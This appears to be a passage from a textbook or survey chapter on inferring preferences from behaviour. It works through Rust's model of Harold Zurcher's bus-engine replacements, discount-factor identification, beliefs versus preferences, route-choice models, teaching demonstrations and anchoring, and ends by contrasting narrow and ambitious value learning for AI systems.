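With more evidence, it can become unnecessary to choose between the rules. The worst-case framework can use stated comparisons as well as demonstrations, and it keeps only the rewards that fit both. Suppose the driver tells us, truthfully, that she would rather take a scenic, fully jammed road than an empty one with no view. Then $w_s+w_t\ge0$, and only the half of the original line from $(0.5,-0.5)$ to $(1,0)$ remains. The coast road is best for every reward on this half, so both rules choose that road, with no possible regret.

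## Studies of human choices

Researchers can check an inferred reward against the true one in a simulation, but not when they study people. Economists have used *dynamic discrete choice* models since the 1980s to infer a person's payoffs from a series of decisions. As with soft optimality, different payoffs can produce the same choices in these models, so economists have to add assumptions to get a single answer.

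### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to keep or replace a bus's engine. Rust had about ten years of odometer readings and repair records, and fitted a model to 8,156 monthly decisions about 104 buses. Across the fleet, the mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000. No fixed mileage limit could produce that spread, so Rust assumed that Zurcher also acted on information missing from the records, such as a driver's report or a lack of space in the workshop.

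The monthly payoffs in the model are

$$\text{keep: }-c(x)+\varepsilon_0,\qquad\text{replace: }-RC-c(0)+\varepsilon_1,$$

where $x$ is the mileage since the last replacement, $c(x)$ is the running cost, $RC$ is the cost of a replacement and the two $\varepsilon$ terms stand for what only Zurcher knew. The running cost includes the passengers' goodwill that the company loses when a bus breaks down. Rust had no data on breakdowns or running costs, so he had to infer the whole of $c(x)$ from the replacements.

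Some of his normalisations are harmless. He set $c(0)=0$, because adding the same amount to both options changes no decision, and he fixed the mean and variance of the $\varepsilon$ terms. One can then convert the results into dollars using the average replacement cost in the company's records, $8,062.

The model also assumes that a replacement costs the same at any mileage, which could be false. If a worn engine is more expensive to rebuild, the inferred running costs will be distorted to make up for the difference, and the model will still fit. Economists disagree about how to describe such assumptions. Kang calls fixing the reward of one action a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can lead to wrong predictions even if the model fits perfectly. Both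 are right, because the assumption is harmless when we only want to describe Zurcher's behaviour but matters when we want to predict what he would do with different buses.

### Did Zurcher plan ahead?

Rust fitted the model with two discount factors. At 0.9999 per month, Zurcher cares about the future almost as much as the present. At 0, he replaces an engine only when this month's savings justify it.

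The inferred running costs depend on whether Zurcher is assumed to be far-sighted or short-sighted. If costs rise linearly with mileage, the far-sighted estimates imply that a bus with 200,000 miles on its engine costs about $90 a month more to run than one with a new engine, while the short-sighted estimates imply about $3,100 more. Both dollar figures are based on the average replacement cost. A company that could remove the extra cost for $500 a month should do so only under the short-sighted estimate.

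The far-sighted version fits the records better, but only if we restrict the shape of the cost curve. The table gives the log-likelihood of the replacement decisions for all 104 buses, where values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Shape of the running costs | Discount factor 0.9999 | Discount factor 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Square root | −299.3 | −302.7 |
| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 |
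| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| Any function of mileage | −261.6 | −261.6 |

If the cost curve is a straight line, the far-sighted model fits clearly better. The advantage disappears with a cubic, and if the curve is unrestricted, the two models fit exactly as well as each other, because some cost curve can explain Zurcher's behaviour at either discount factor. Rust preferred the straight-line and square-root versions because they were simple and agreed with what he knew about buses. His tests could not reject any of the shapes he tried.

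Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated the analysis after correcting an error in how the original program coded mileage. With linear costs, the test still rejects short-sightedness, with a p-value of 0.0003 for all the buses together. The evidence is weaker, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.05, when Ferrall treats the newer and older buses separately, as Rust's own tests had suggested. The replication confirms the calculation but also assumes linear costs.

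### Learning how much someone cares about the future

A better way to find the discount factor is to use a variable that affects the future but not today's payoffs. Economists call the assumption that it doesn't affect today's payoffs an *exclusion restriction*.

Suppose Zurcher has two kinds of bus with the same mileage and running costs this month. One kind will stay in service. The company will scrap the other at the end of the month, and a new engine would not raise its scrap value. If Zurcher ignores the future, he will replace engines equally often in both. Suppose instead he replaces 5% of the engines in the first kind and 1% in the second. The log-odds of replacement then differ by 1.65, which must be the discounted future benefit of a new engine.

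To get the discount factor, we also need the benefit before discounting. For a soft-optimal agent, the value of a state equals the $Q$ value of replacing minus the log of the probability of replacing. The $Q$ value of replacing is the same at every mileage, so it cancels when we compare an old engine with a new one. If Zurcher would replace an old engine next month with probability 6% and a new one with probability 1%, the new engine is worth $\log(0.06/0.01)=1.79$ more next month. The discount factor is therefore $1.65/1.79\approx0.92$.

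This reasoning fails if the two kinds of bus differ today, for example because mechanics neglect buses that are about to be scrapped. It also assumes that Zurcher knows which buses the company will scrap. According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that suitable restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor if people's expectations are correct. In 2024, Yao and colleagues instead used experts with different planning horizons to identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

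### Price changes and new circumstances

Whether a change in prices or policy acts as a second environment, as economists often hope, depends on what changes. Suppose two rewards differ only by potential shaping, so that $r'=r+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$. If the price of engines rises, both rewards for replacing an engine fall by the same amount $\Delta$. The rewards still differ only by the same shaping, so someone with either reward would respond to the price in the same way.

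We cannot determine which of these rewards is right from a price change alone, but we can learn how much a dollar is worth to the person. If we know that value, we can predict the response to a new price without knowing which reward is right. We can learn more about the discount factor from a price rise announced for next year, because it changes future payoffs but not present ones.

Only changes in what actions lead to can separate $r$ from $r'$. Madison's bus company made such a change in 1979, when it bought new buses and moved some older ones to charter work and low-mileage routes. The older buses' engines then wore out more slowly, so Zurcher faced a different decision problem. Rust left these buses out of his main analysis. They would have been an imperfect experiment anyway, because lighter use is a substitute for maintenance and the company chose which buses to use less.

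Researchers often want to predict the effects of a policy that has never been tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little over time. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other taxes. The model predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The second environment exists only in the model, so the forecast relies on the model's assumptions about preferences.

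Field experiments can test whether inferred rewards predict behaviour in new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, by Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues (2026), in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change. These successes are good evidence that inferred rewards can do this under the right assumptions. Lee and colleagues' study of serial fiction relied on an unusually plausible assumption, namely that a reader who abandons a story gets zero payoff from it afterwards.

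### Preferences and beliefs

A driver who avoids the highway may dislike traffic, or she may wrongly believe that the highway is jammed. To separate the two, most economists assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. Without that assumption, the person's beliefs must be inferred along with the reward. In the earlier example with 100 states and 5 actions, the policy provides 400 independent numbers, but beliefs about transitions alone could involve 49,500.

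Rawat and Rust point out that *model-free* methods, which do not estimate the transition probabilities, still implicitly assume that people expected what actually happened after each action, because the methods learn from those outcomes.

One solution is to study people whose reward we already know. We can reasonably assume, for example, that a professional tennis player wants to win the game when serving. Anderson and colleagues used this assumption to infer players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning, and concluded that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve suboptimally. Mu and colleagues likewise traced laboratory subjects' mistakes to beliefs that depart from Bayes' rule. Both groups studied beliefs by fixing the reward in advance, which we cannot do when we want to learn someone's values.

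Cognitive scientists have tried to infer a person's beliefs and desires together. In Baker and colleagues' model, an observer assumes that a person plans sensibly given beliefs that may be false, and looks for the beliefs and desires that best explain the person's actions. Rawat and Rust nevertheless find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling a failure to optimise from a mistaken belief. The planner-reward argument implies that behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two.

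### Route choice

Travel data is plentiful enough to fit very large models, so travel research is a good place to see what accurate prediction does and does not establish. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews this research and rates the evidence for each kind of claim. The evidence is strongest for tasks such as planning across whole networks, filling in incomplete journeys and generating daily schedules, but limited for real interventions and for transfer from one road network to another.

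Travellers' preferences are hard to infer from their routes because we do not know which other routes they considered. Someone who never takes a quiet back road may dislike it or may not know that it exists. Older models need a list of candidate routes, and a badly chosen list can bias the estimated preferences. Newer *recursive* models avoid the list by treating a journey as a series of choices between connecting roads. These models allow for every possible route, but we still do not know which ones the traveller knew about.

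Tran and colleagues warn that a reward that reproduces current journeys may still fail to predict the effects of a toll or a road closure. Drivers change their routes in response, which alters travel times on the roads that stay open, so predicting the result requires a model of congestion as well as a reward. Potential shaping is a lesser obstacle. A closure removes some actions and a toll adds a known cost, so for a single driver, the shaping ambiguity affects neither prediction if the remaining roads lead where they did before and we know how much she values money. If prices never varied in the data, we have to guess that value.

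The review therefore matches each claim to a suitable test. Researchers can test prediction on held-out journeys from the same network, and transfer on journeys from a different one. To test whether a model has recovered preferences, they need an intervention or data from a simulation whose true reward they know.

### People who know they are teaching

The people in these studies were pursuing their own goals, but people behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues showed this in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), which tested a Bayesian model of teaching by demonstration in two experiments with people moving through small grids. In one, stepping on a tile could be safe or lose points, depending on its colour. Some participants simply did the task, and others demonstrated it for another person. As the model predicted, the demonstrators chose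 paths that revealed more about the task, even when those paths were less efficient. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also learned more from the demonstrators' paths than from the other participants' paths, although the algorithms had no model of teaching.

An observer can learn more about a reward when someone is deliberately showing it, and more still when the observer knows this. Suppose a green tile is either safe or costs 3 points, and each step costs 1. A route over the tile is two steps longer than the direct route. A soft-optimal walker who isn't trying to show anything takes the longer route 12% of the time if the tile is safe and 0.7% if it is not. After seeing the walker's choice, an observer who started with even odds assigns the truth an average probability of 53%.

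Now suppose the walker is teaching and chooses each route in proportion to how strongly it would make that observer believe the truth. She takes the longer route 67% of the time when the tile is safe. The observer's average probability for the truth rises to 64%, even though they still think she is simply walking. An observer who knows she is teaching reaches 68%. For this observer, the direct route is also informative, because a teacher would probably have crossed a safe tile.

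The same inference is harmful if the person was not teaching. When the tile is safe and the walker is only trying to reach her destination, an observer that assumes she is teaching gives "safe" an average probability of only 34%, because it interprets her usual direct route as a warning. Anyone who collects demonstrations for a curriculum should therefore record whether participants thought they were doing the task or showing someone else how to do it. If they switched from doing to showing halfway through, the meaning of the data would change even if the environments and the participants' rewards stayed the same.

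### When earlier questions change later answers

The order of a curriculum may also affect the person. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec played people an unpleasant sound and asked whether they would listen to it again, for 10 cents in one group and 50 cents in another. Participants then stated the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group for about 40. Within each group, people sensibly asked for more money to hear longer sounds.

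An observer could learn from either group that people prefer shorter sounds. But whether someone would listen to a sound for 50 cents would often depend on an arbitrary number they had heard earlier, and collecting more answers from the same session would not remove that effect.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the effect of order. Participants were shown the same three suggested prices in either rising or falling order, and the first price had a lasting influence on how much they asked for. This resembles the finding for the maze agents whose first goal affected what they learned from the second, although the causes may be quite different.

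Later studies found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis reported in 2012 that a similar procedure had very weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods and none on how they valued lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the sound experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. These results are a reason not to assume that people's preferences are generally this easy to move. The risk of moving them is probably greatest for unfamiliar experiences, which is a concern because an informative curriculum would deliberately include unfamiliar choices.

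Researchers can separate the effect of order on people's choices from its effect on the algorithm. They could give two randomly assigned groups the same environments in opposite orders, then fit each group's choices with a batch method that ignores order. Any systematic difference between the inferred rewards would mean that order had affected people's choices. Shuffling the demonstrations after collecting them tests only whether order affects the algorithm.

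### Limits on a curriculum for human values

The theorems about several environments are most useful when the experimenter can change the consequences of actions. Researchers can do this in a game, but they cannot give someone a different family or career to see what she would choose. Laboratory tasks allow more control, but Rust, defending his choice of subject, noted that participants may have little incentive to choose well and too little time to learn. His subject, Zurcher, had more than 20 years of experience and a job to keep. People's choices tend to be least representative of their considered preferences in the environments that researchers can vary freely.

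Dangerous and rare choices are also missing from the record. Rust's model covers engines with up to 450,000 miles, but no engine in the data got much past 387,000. Beyond that mileage, the assumed cost curve determines the prediction. The gap in the data is much larger for decisions about war or a serious pandemic, and people's answers to hypothetical questions may not match what they would do.

The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* sets these practical limits aside and considers what would be possible in principle with unlimited data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment with false memories of their life so far. Even this might not be enough. One commenter on the essay objects that a person with different life experiences would have different values, so the simulations would no longer reveal the original person's values.

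The essay's author replies that the simulations could start from the person as they are now and only add experiences. That fixes the starting point, but later experiences could still pull the person's values in different directions. The author also broadly agrees that hearing only one convincing moral argument would leave someone with different goals than hearing only another. Another participant hopes that the order of arguments rarely matters for what people care about most. None of them offers evidence, and the anchoring experiments cannot settle the question because they tested the prices people put on an unpleasant sound, not their moral commitments.

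The commenter who raised the objection also suggests learning in two stages. The system would first learn how people want to live while they work out their values, and would then learn only from people who live that way. The author answers that this assumes people are not mistaken about how they want to live. The proposal would still need a model of human error, though perhaps a more plausible one than most.

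### Narrow and ambitious goals

*Ambitious value learning* aims to infer a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI system could pursue it more capably than people can. *Narrow value learning* aims to learn only what people want in a particular task. Most of the successes in this section are narrow. For example, a bus company that wants to forecast its demand for engines needs to know how Zurcher weighs repairs against breakdowns, but doesn't need to know his other values.

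Narrow goals are also easier mathematically. A reward only has to give the right behaviour in the environments where someone will use it, and that can be possible even when the full reward is not identifiable. In a familiar task, the important choices are common, so researchers can observe them. People can also notice bad recommendations and correct them before they do much harm. Evidence from driving is somewhat encouraging. Rawat and Rust cite work by Zhuang and colleagues in which rewards learned from human drivers usefully guided self-driving cars in situations outside the training data.

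But how narrow a task is depends on where the system operates. Rawat and Rust warn that a car using a reward learned in a city may fail on country roads, where traffic behaves differently, if the method confused drivers' preferences with the way city traffic moves. The task is still driving, but the city data don't cover country roads. Similarly, a system that books travel could begin by weighing prices and departure times and later have to decide whether a customer should miss a meeting to visit a sick relative. Its records of past bookings would be little help with that choice, and the safest response would be to ask the customer.
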